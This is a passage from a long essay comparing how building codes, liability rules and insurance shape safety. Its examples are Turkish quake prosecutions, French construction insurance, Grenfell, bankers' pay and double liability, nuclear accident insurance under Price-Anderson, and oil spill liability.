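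In some places the ground shook harder than the highest level the current code covers (*2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Doublet*, 2026), so not every collapse is evidence of a broken rule. But schools in the region, many of them modern, did well. Only about 5 percent of some 20,000 education buildings collapsed or suffered moderate to severe damage.

The criminal courts have since imposed long sentences. In July 2026 a contractor received 17 years and four months over 123 deaths in one block, and two municipal officials received six years and eight months each, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Müteahhit suçlamaları reddetmişti! 123 kişinin öldüğü Ebrar Sitesi davasında karar* (2026). In another case, a court sentenced two bakery operators who had cut through columns in a building where 35 people died to eight years, but released them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Court in quake zone frees column-cutters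 despite 35 deaths* reported in September. Human Rights Watch's *Lack of Justice* (2024) criticised the lack of investigations into the officials who had approved unsafe buildings. Some officials have since gone to prison, but punishment that arrives many years after construction, and only if an earthquake strikes, is a weak incentive to build safely.

One of these cases counts against the idea that builders take care when they share the danger. A court in Malatya sentenced a contractor to ten years over a building in which the contractor's own spouse and two children had died, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Malatya'da 9 kişinin öldüğü Madencioğlu Apartmanı davasında karar çıktı*. The contractor had at least as much at stake as Hammurabi's builder. A single case proves little, but builders will live in their own unsafe building if they don't believe it is dangerous.

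### Ten-year liability and compulsory insurance in France

France relies on codes too, but it gives liability and insurance a much larger role. Since 1804, its Civil Code has made builders liable for ten years for serious defects. But owners spent years in court establishing whether the architect or the contractor was to blame, and sometimes the firm at fault had gone bankrupt by then. The Spinetta law of January 1978, named after the head of the commission that proposed it, addressed both problems.

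Under the 1978 law, architects, contractors and others who build for an owner are liable for damage that threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for use. Later buyers can claim as well. Even builders who worked carefully are liable unless they prove that the damage had an outside cause. The law also requires the owner to buy insurance that pays for repairs, and each builder to buy insurance that covers the ten-year liability.

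If a deep crack appears in the seventh year, the owner claims on the first policy. The insurer has 60 days to decide whether the policy covers the damage and 90 days to make an offer. It pays for the repair and then recovers the money from the builders' insurers. The builder paid for the full ten years of cover when the work began, so the builder's policy still applies if the builder has since gone out of business, and the law doesn't need to stop companies from dissolving.

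From the late 1920s, French insurers monitored builders' care by covering the ten-year liability only if an independent engineering bureau checked the plans and the work. The 1978 law made these bureaus a regulated profession. The state approves them, they may not design or build anything themselves, and the law requires their checks on tall buildings and many public ones. Insurers often ask for these checks on other large projects.

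In France the client hires the inspector, whereas in Turkey the contractor did. This is an improvement, but a smaller one when the client is a developer who plans to sell the flats immediately. The insurer has a stronger interest in an honest report because it will pay for the defects. Since the 1980s a French industry body has collected insurers' reports on damaged buildings and published the most common faults, much as American anaesthetists did with closed malpractice claims.

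Ten-year cover works only if the insurer stays solvent for ten years. Several foreign insurers that had sold such policies in France collapsed in 2018, including the Danish company Alpha Insurance, and policyholders had to look for someone else to pay their claims. The French system compensates owners faster than lawsuits did, but it is hard to tell whether it has also led to better buildings, because the law changed for the whole country at once and left no group for comparison.

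### Grenfell Tower and the certifiers

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Britain had building regulations, test laboratories, product certificates and local inspectors, but none of them stopped the panels from being installed.

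The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from tests more than a decade before the fire that they burned far worse when folded into the boxlike shape later used at Grenfell. The inquiry found that Arconic had concealed the danger, but the company has denied misleading anyone. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a fire test in 2014 using extra fire-resistant boards, which it then left out of its description of the test.

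The inquiry also blamed the bodies that were supposed to catch such conduct. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier whose customers are manufacturers, issued a misleading certificate for the panels. The inquiry criticised the Building Research Establishment, the former government laboratory that ran the fire tests, for poor practices that left it open to manipulation. The council's building control department did not properly examine the design. Private inspectors, who compete with councils for this work in England, have a commercial reason to keep builders happy. As in Turkey, inspectors and certifiers often depended on the businesses they checked.

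### The Building Safety Act and companies that no longer exist

The Building Safety Act 2022 changed both regulation and liability. For tall residential buildings in England, a new regulator must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before anyone moves in. Approvals for new buildings were meant to take 12 weeks, but in 2025 they often took more than twice as long, and developers said the delays were holding up new homes.

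The Act extended the six-year limit for claims over unsafe homes to 15 years for homes completed after June 2022 and to 30 years for older ones. It also let owners and residents sue manufacturers of dangerous construction products. Its most unusual provisions extend liability beyond the company set up for a project. The High Court can make associated companies, such as a parent or sister company, share the original company's liability if that is "just and equitable", even after the original company has dissolved. A tribunal can separately order developers and their associates to contribute to repair costs, whether or not anyone was at fault.

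Courts and tribunals have used these powers broadly. In January 2024 a tribunal ordered the developer of the former Olympic athletes' village in London and its parent company to pay about £18 million towards fire safety repairs, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in July 2025. In December 2024 the High Court made its first order against a parent company, over a botched rooftop development by a subsidiary in liquidation. In January 2025 another tribunal made a developer and more than 70 associated companies jointly responsible for about £13 million of repairs to a tower in Stevenage, north of London. In December 2025 the High Court made companies in the Ardmore construction group responsible for liabilities of a contractor in administration, including some that no court had yet established.

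The longer time limits also help developers recover money from their designers. In *URS v BDW* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a developer to sue the structural engineers of defective towers it had paid to repair, even though it no longer owned the buildings.

These decisions show that the law can make a corporate group pay for defects even when it built through a company set up for a single project, at least if the rest of the group has money. The decisions could not have affected how safely these buildings were built, because the companies had finished them before the Act existed. But a parent company planning a tower today has a reason to care about defects that may appear in 2040. It may respond by building better, or by selling the subsidiary's future projects to a buyer with fewer assets to lose.

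### Separating the effects of codes from those of liability

The Florida and California studies measured the effects of codes, and the Californian evidence is stronger. Builders of older and newer houses on the same Californian street worked under broadly similar liability law, so a change in liability is unlikely to explain why the newer houses survived. Liability may still have contributed. Breaking a safety rule is often strong evidence of negligence, so a builder who ignores the code is easier to sue, and some builders may have complied for that reason. The studies therefore don't show what codes would achieve without liability.

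There is no comparable measurement of what liability achieves without a change in the code. Faster repairs in France and the English orders against parent companies are evidence that victims get paid, but we can infer little from them about how carefully anyone builds.

England may eventually provide a better test, because the 15-year limit applies to new homes of every height, while only tall buildings need the new regulator's approval. Researchers could compare defects in low-rise homes completed shortly before and after June 2022, although they would need to allow for other changes in the building rules at about the same time. Many of the defects will not be discovered until the 2030s.

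## Banking: what bonus rules and bankers' own liability did to risk

A building code can specify how thick a foundation must be, but nobody can list the loans and trades that every bank should refuse, because a trade that protects one bank may ruin another. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required banks to have more shareholders' money to absorb losses, and also tried to change what individual bankers gain and lose from the risks they choose.

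### A bonus without a share in losses

Suppose a trade has a 90 percent chance of gaining $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion. On average, the bank loses $110 million, because its expected gain is $90 million and its expected loss is $200 million. A trader who gets 2 percent of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss can expect to earn $1.8 million from the same trade, and so has a financial incentive to make it.

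Now suppose the bank is holding back $20 million of the trader's past bonuses and will cancel them if the trade loses money. The trader's expected bonus is still $1.8 million, but the expected forfeiture is $2 million. The trader would lose $0.2 million on average, and so declines the trade.

The remedy works only if the numbers are right, as some variations show:

| Situation | Expected bonus | Expected forfeit | Trader's net gain |
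|---|---|---|---|
| No deferred pay | $1.8m | $0 | $1.8m |
| $20m deferred | $1.8m | $2m | –$0.2m |
| $5m deferred | $1.8m | $0.5m | $1.3m |
| $20m deferred, but half of losses surface after the bank has paid it out | $1.8m | $1m | $0.8m |
| $20m deferred, 1% chance of losing $20bn | $1.98m | $0.2m | $1.78m |

A new trader who has not yet built up much deferred pay still takes the bet, as does one who expects the loss to surface late. The last row shows the most worrying case, a trade almost as bad for the bank as the original, with an expected loss of $101 million, but with a disaster that is a tenth as likely and ten times as large. The trader is also less likely to forfeit pay, but the amount forfeited cannot grow with the loss, so the bank would need to hold back more than $198 million to make this trader refuse.

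We have also assumed that the bank's owners want the trader to refuse, but they may profit if the trader accepts. Suppose shareholders supplied $500 million of the bank's funding, and depositors and lenders supplied the rest. Ignoring the trader's pay, the shareholders' expected gain from the original trade is $90 million. They can lose no more than their $500 million, so their expected loss is only $50 million. This leaves them with an expected net gain of $40 million, while creditors or taxpayers bear the other $1.5 billion of the loss if the trade fails. Creditors who understood this would demand higher interest, unless they expected the government to rescue them.

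Shareholders in that position could easily offset the deferral. Raising the trader's share of gains from 2 to 3 percent would increase the expected bonus to $2.7 million, more than the expected forfeit, and the trader would accept again. Deferral makes the trader care about the bank's losses, but not about losses that the bank's owners don't bear.

### What bank executives lost in 2008

The American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed in 2008. Their chief executives each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the share price peaks of early 2007. Many commentators concluded that bad incentives could not have been the problem, since nobody would knowingly risk losing that much money.

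*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates how much money the top five executives of each bank had taken out before the collapse, in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106m | $850m |

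Each team therefore took out far more than its holdings were worth at the start, while investors who held their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses it had paid for earlier years' record profits.

Both banks already deferred pay, generally making executives wait five years before selling shares they had received as compensation. But long-serving executives had older awards they could sell every year, and Bebchuk and colleagues found that both banks' executive teams did so throughout the period. A five-year delay therefore restrains executives who have worked at a bank for decades much less than it restrains newcomers.

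The figures don't prove that the executives gambled deliberately. They would have made much more if their banks had survived, and the many shares they still held in 2008 suggest they did not see the collapse coming. Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that the executives had an incentive to raise short-term results at the risk of a large loss later. Two banks are also too few to show whether such incentives changed behaviour.

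Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared 95 American banks. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did not do better, contrary to what we would expect if poor incentives had caused the losses. The researchers measured how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1 percent rise in the share price. A one standard deviation increase in this figure was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Large cash bonuses and stock options did not predict worse results after accounting for other differences between the banks.

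The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares in the crash, although the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares they already held, and a search of official filings found none who had used financial contracts to hedge against a fall.

The evidence that larger stakes went with worse returns is weaker than the evidence that they did not help. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no significant link with share returns when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars.

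The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether chief executives shared their shareholders' interests, and in a bank that runs mostly on borrowed money those interests can favour risk, as they did when the shareholders in our example wanted the bad trade. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) cites work by Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú that fits this reading. It found that before the crisis, equity incentives were especially conducive to default in banks with heavy debts. Timing also seems to have mattered. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kolasinski and Yang in which institutions whose chief executives could cash out sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into distress.

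### The rules that followed

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, published principles for bankers' pay. Banks were to adjust bonuses for risk and defer them long enough for the risks to show up. Accompanying standards suggested deferring 40 to 60 percent of senior staff's variable pay for at least three years. In 2010 the European Union wrote similar requirements into law, and Britain adopted its Remuneration Code.

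The EU then went further than the international principles. Since 2014, it has capped a banker's variable pay at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agree. The cap still applies to EU banks in 2026.

Britain had the strictest deferral rules. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that by 2021 British banks had to defer variable pay for three to seven years and could claw it back for seven to ten. The rules covered "material risk-takers" well below board level, including 1,746 people at Barclays.

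Britain has since loosened these rules. It removed the bonus cap in October 2023, and Barclays later told senior bankers that they could earn bonuses of up to ten times salary, up from twice salary. In October 2025 Britain also shortened deferral, the time bankers wait to receive their bonuses. The longest deferral had been seven years, after which the banker had to keep the award for another 6 to 12 months, as the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* explains. Regulators first proposed cutting the seven years to five, but the final rules set a single minimum of four years for all material risk-takers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Senior managers can also now receive part of the money each year from the start instead of waiting until the third year. Sam Woods, the deputy governor responsible for bank supervision, said the changes would cut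 red tape without encouraging the reckless pay of the years before 2008, as FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* reported.

The United States has never finished its main rule on bankers' pay. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six federal agencies to write joint rules against pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed one version in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, which would have made the largest institutions defer 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for up to four years and allowed clawback for seven. In 2024 four of the agencies proposed the 2016 version again, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join them. A separate rule, in force since 2023, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to recover executives' bonuses if the accounts behind them turn out to be wrong, but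 it does not cover bonuses based on accurately reported profits from a trade that later failed.

### Making one named person responsible

After the British bank HBOS failed in 2008, the regulator fined only one of its executives. In a large bank, decisions pass through so many committees that it is hard to prove who was responsible for any of them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to establish responsibility in advance. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and signs a statement listing the parts of the business they are responsible for. The regulator can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas and the regulator shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This resembles negligence, except that the manager pays a fine to the state rather than damages to a victim. A separate criminal offence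 carries up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

The case of TSB, a British retail bank, shows how the regime works. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later they personally fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer who had been in charge of the work, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the main supplier was ready.

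Such cases have been rare, and nobody has measured whether the regime made banks safer. Most firms told the regulator in a 2020 evaluation that the regime had improved behaviour, but firms are poor judges of that. The UK government and regulators proposed in July 2025 to make the regime less burdensome. The bonus changes of the same year, however, make senior managers slightly more accountable, because banks setting their bonuses must now consider how well those managers dealt with the supervisor's concerns.

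### What the pay rules changed

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the British code of 2010 and systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the whole financial system. After 2010, this risk rose at both banks and other firms in the UK, but less at the banks, as the code's supporters would hope. Bank chief executives also left voluntarily more often than those at other British firms.

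Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* overstates these results when it presents them as showing that the rules generally reduced risky investing by financial institutions. De Angelis and colleagues point out that the difference in systemic risk disappears when British banks are compared with banks in the EU or the United States. Banks everywhere were facing tougher rules at the time, so a British bank may have become safer than a British supermarket for reasons unrelated to bonuses.

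The EU bonus cap has a worse record. Colonnello and colleagues collected the contracts of executives at 45 large banks in 14 countries from 2010 to 2016. They compared executives whose contracts had allowed bonuses above the cap with those whose contracts already complied. Banks cut the affected executives' maximum bonuses and raised their fixed pay, so their expected pay hardly changed. Few executives left, apart from chief executives of poorly performing banks.

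Banks with more affected executives did not become safer, and by several measures they became riskier. Higher fixed pay may explain this. Suppose an executive has a salary of €1 million and a bonus of up to €3 million, and usually gets half the maximum bonus, for an expected €2.5 million a year. The bank can comply with a one-to-one cap at the same expected cost by offering a salary of €1.67 million and a bonus of up to €1.67 million. In a disastrous year with no bonus, the executive now gets €1.67 million instead of €1 million, and so has less reason to fear such a year.

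Europe was also recovering from a debt crisis and introducing new capital rules in those years. Colonnello and colleagues tried to allow for both, but they call their evidence suggestive. The published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), claims only that risk did not fall.

Britain removed the cap while EU banks remained under it, so De Angelis and colleagues could test the effect of lifting it by comparing British and EU banks before and after the announcements. Top managers' total pay at British banks rose by about 19 percent relative to EU banks, with variable pay up by 32 percent and fixed pay down by 15 percent. Banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 returned to them most strongly, after almost a decade under the cap.

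The study found little sign that extreme losses became more likely, judging by share prices and the cost of insuring the banks' debts against default. But UK banks borrowed more relative to their own funds, and their beta, the usual measure of how much a share moves with the market, rose by 15 to 22 percent. Shareholders did not gain from the banks' new freedom, possibly because banks bid against each other for the same people and pay went up everywhere.

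In the last two studies, beta rose both when the EU introduced the cap and when Britain removed it. Both effects could be real, since the cap had raised fixed pay and its removal had strengthened bonuses. But it seems at least as likely that one or both comparisons picked up something else. For example, the British government first announced its plan to remove the cap in September 2022, during turmoil in Britain's financial markets. The follow-up has also been short and has not included a crisis on the scale of 2008, so it provides little evidence about rare, very large losses.

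### When deferral backfires

Hoffmann and his co-authors offer a theoretical reason to expect such mixed results. Shareholders write bankers' contracts, and any who wanted risk before the regulator stepped in will still want it afterwards. Pay rules only change what it costs shareholders to get the behaviour they want.

In the model, a deferral rule acts as a kind of tax on shareholders. Bankers would rather have money now than in seven years, so a bank that must defer bonuses has to offer more. If the rule raises the cost of rewarding risk-taking more than the cost of rewarding prudence, shareholders will ask for more prudence. But bankers also need a reward for managing risks carefully, usually a bonus that depends on the bank's survival. A long compulsory delay makes that reward expensive, and shareholders may then pay a higher salary instead and accept less careful risk management.

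Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably reduces risk if the banker has attractive offers elsewhere. If the banker has no such offers, the result depends on how quickly bad decisions become apparent. Very long deferral always backfires in the model. A regulator can't determine from the model whether four years is moderate or seven is too long, and the answer could differ between a trader and a risk manager at the same bank. The model gives some support to Britain's decision to shorten the deferral period, though the regulators' stated aim was to cut red tape.

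Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put in more of their own money, and would use pay rules only where regulators cannot raise capital requirements far enough. This applies the economists' minimum asset requirement to banks. In our example, shareholders with $500 million at stake wanted the bad trade. With more than $900 million at stake, their expected loss would exceed the expected gain of $90 million, so they would themselves want to write contracts that discourage the trade.

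### Bankers and shareholders who owed their banks' debts

Another way to give owners more to lose is to make them pay some of the bank's debts themselves. American law did this for about seventy years. Under the National Bank Act of 1863, if a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. Many states had the same rule, known as double liability, for the banks they chartered.

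In our example, double liability could have changed the shareholders' minds. If the face value of their shares was also $500 million, they could lose $1 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million against an expected gain of $90 million. But the rule works only if shareholders can pay. Macey and Miller, two law professors who studied its history in 1992, found that the officials who wound up failed national banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. At that rate the shareholders' expected loss would be $75 million, and the trade would be attractive again.

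Bank presidents usually owned shares, so the rule also put their households' wealth at risk. The amount at risk depended partly on when they had married. Traditionally, a husband controlled his wife's property and his creditors could take it. New England's states later passed laws that protected the wife's property, but only in marriages that took place after the law. Two bank presidents in the same state, under the same banking rules, could therefore have very different amounts to lose.

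*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

The differences were greatest among managers whose liability had fallen the most, so liability is a better explanation than age. Managers who married later may have been younger, and young bankers might take more risks under any law, but youth alone would not produce that pattern.

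More careful banks might also have refused useful loans. The researchers checked this with data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census, as they explain in a Cato Institute brief. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which required a large upfront investment, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital had married before or after the law. The test covers only steam power, but it gives no sign that the bankers' greater liability held industry back.

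Studies of shareholder liability mostly found a similar pattern. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability, and so could lose only what they had invested, were 29 percent more likely to become distressed. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks with extra shareholder liability borrowed less and could survive larger loan losses. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, also found less risk under double liability, but not during periods of widespread financial distress.

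However, in a careful study, *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) compared banks in New York and New Jersey and found no evidence that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. They suggest that it made shareholders more cautious, because they had more to lose, but gave depositors less reason to watch the bank, because they knew shareholders would help to repay them. Deposits at double-liability banks were steadier during the Depression, so the rule may have protected banks against runs even where it did not make managers more careful.

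### Why the older evidence looks stronger

Banks could not easily offset the historical rules. They could not change a state's marriage law, and they could only partly make up for double liability by paying shareholders higher dividends. By contrast, a bank that faces a bonus cap can quickly raise salaries, and most did. Researchers studying the historical rules can also compare banks with different liability in the same region, under similar economic conditions, whereas modern pay rules usually apply to all the large banks in a country at once.

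The older studies also cover actual bank failures, which liability is supposed to prevent. Researchers can count the banks that failed in the 1870s and the 1930s, but those who study bonus rules introduced after 2008 mostly have to infer risk from market prices. Those prices may be wrong about the rare losses that matter most, as they were in 2006.

The historical comparisons still have weaknesses. States chose their own liability rules, and a state that imposed double liability may also have supervised its banks more strictly. Aldunate and colleagues tried to address this by also comparing national banks, which followed the same rules on both sides of a state border. Bankers who planned to take large risks also had a reason to seek charters in states with limited liability, so part of the difference may reflect who entered banking there rather than how liability changed bankers' conduct.

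Most banks at the time were also small and local, and their managers often owned a substantial part of them. Depositors had no federal insurance before 1934 and could ruin a bank they distrusted by withdrawing their money, which gave managers another reason for caution. The shareholders of a large bank today include pension funds and millions of small investors, who cannot watch its traders and would be much harder to collect from. Shareholders in the earlier period could also try to escape liability by selling before their bank failed, so in 1913 Congress kept anyone who had sold in the 60 days before a failure liable.

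Double liability lost political support in the Depression, when it ruined many shareholders who had played no part in running their banks and still left depositors with losses. Congress introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933 and phased out double liability for national banks over the next few years.

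## Nuclear power, oil spills and vaccines: liability for very large losses

When Congress stopped making shareholders pay their banks' debts, it relied on deposit insurance instead. Two decades later it faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where one accident could cost more than any company owned. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident records to help them price it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to guarantee money for victims and remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

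### Who pays after a nuclear accident

A reactor accident might be the fault of the operator, the designer or a supplier of faulty valves. Under the Act, the operator's cover pays in every case, an arrangement that lawyers call channelling. It saves victims from having to work out whose insurer to pursue, and insurers from having to cover the same accident several times. After the most serious accidents, the operator also can't defend itself by arguing that it was careful, which makes its liability close to strict. One drawback is that the valve supplier has little to fear from a lawsuit.

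The money comes in layers. The amounts below are from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, last updated in 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
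| Surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond the ceiling | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators must buy the first layer of insurance, which costs an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. They pay nothing for the second layer until there is an accident. If an accident caused $5 billion of harm, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The operator that had the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as the others. Payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

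The industry's total liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further relief above that cap, but the law doesn't specify a source of funds. The cap falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme.

European countries rely more on taxpayers. Under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country's government at least €500 million and other member governments at least €300 million (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026). The American scheme also began with government money behind the private insurance, but in 1975 Congress started to replace that money with the shared payments.

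Owners can make those payments only if they have the money. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, looked at reactors owned by limited liability companies. These companies raise the same concern as the single-ship companies in the oil trade, which is that the owner may be unable to pay.

The scheme's only large test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled a class action over economic losses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. The accident showed that this first layer of insurance can pay victims quickly, but no accident has triggered the shared payments.

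In 2021 the Commission recommended renewing the Act for only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress instead extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

### Did shared payments make operators police each other?

An operator that may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant has a reason to care how that plant is run. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact". He says that operators realised after Three Mile Island that they were each other's insurers and immediately set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

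The dates don't fit this explanation well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the shared payment system dated from 1975, yet operators created no effective body to police each other until after the accident. Other owners did not have to make a shared payment for the accident.

The expected payments are also small. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole second layer. The owner of one reactor would expect to pay about $150,000 a year for accidents at the other 94, about a tenth of the average insurance premium for a site. Sharing also weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents at its own reactor, because an operator that causes one pays only about 1 percent of the second layer.

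Owners probably had more to fear from the public and the regulator. After Three Mile Island, a mistake at any plant could turn voters against all of them. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and Trout reports that other owners pressed the two to settle. The title of the main history of this period, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, refers to that shared fear.

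According to an account published by the National Academies, a committee of electricity companies proposed INPO soon after the accident. One of its main jobs was to spread information. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, essentially the same failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a shift supervisor worked out what was wrong and prevented any damage. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who did not realise they needed to close off a stuck valve.

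The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced staff to inspect and grade plants, and circulates good practice. Membership is voluntary in principle, but insurance makes it hard to refuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, is now the only company that sells this insurance. It insures only INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums.

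INPO can also take its concerns beyond a company's managers. In 1987 the Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had repeatedly warned the plant's owner. It then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

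Rees considers this self-regulation a surprising success. Devanney writes that every measure of plant performance improved, but acknowledges that much of the rise in plants' output came from growing demand for electricity. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) was much more critical of the Commission, and found that some "high priority" safety issues had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, a problem that years of inspections had missed.

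Every American operator joined INPO, and the Commission tightened its own rules at about the same time, so nobody can measure INPO's separate effect. The history shows that rival companies can inspect each other seriously when an accident at one would hurt them all. It gives much less support to the idea that shared payments are enough to make them do so, because INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

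### How large is the subsidy?

Critics object that operators pay for only part of the risk they create. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a campaign group, calls the Act a "major legacy subsidy". The economist Anthony Heyes (*Regulation* magazine, 2002) compares it to an offer to pay someone's car insurance, which is worth money even if the driver never crashes.

The subsidy equals the extra premium operators would pay for full cover. Nobody sells such cover, so researchers must estimate its price. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first attempt in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), by extrapolating from the premiums operators paid for the insurance they did buy. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used government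 studies of how likely accidents were and how much damage they would do.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Up to $33 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About a tenth of that |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $600,000 |

None of these figures is reliable. Heyes writes that the first two assume someone at the insurance company knows the true odds, when in fact there is "symmetric ignorance". He also puts the subsidy at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which does not match his own estimate. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even $33 million comes to about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

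The Congressional Budget Office's numbers have a similar problem. The Office estimates that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years. That averages $15,000 a year, so either the $600,000 includes other accidents or one of the figures is wrong. The Office warns that its estimate is imprecise, but argues that even a subsidy ten times as large would add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

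The value of the subsidy depends mainly on the probability of a disaster. Suppose an accident costs $200 billion, close to the Japanese government's estimates for the 2011 Fukushima accident. The American scheme would leave about $184 billion of that uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth about $184,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth about $18 million.

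*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) defends ceilings because bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. A ceiling well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, leaves victims better off than unlimited liability that nobody can pay. This is a good argument about compensation but a weaker one about safety, because the operator at fault pays at most about $166 million per reactor beyond its insurance, and the largest American operators are worth far more than that. The operator would also lose the plant and its reputation, but Heyes doubts that these losses come close to the harm a worst-case accident would do. The ceiling therefore leaves more of accident prevention to the regulator.

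### Oil spills: a ceiling that careless companies lose

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The Act makes shipowners and operators of offshore wells strictly liable for clean-up costs and damage. It caps their liability, but the caps do not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. States can also impose their own uncapped liability. Shipowners therefore treated their liability as practically unlimited, and some prepared to split up their fleets.

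Larger ships need a certificate showing that their owners can pay up to the liability limit. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's shipping refused to provide the necessary guarantees, and new companies formed to sell them. A separate federal fund, funded mostly by a tax on each barrel of oil, pays for spills when the polluter can't or won't.

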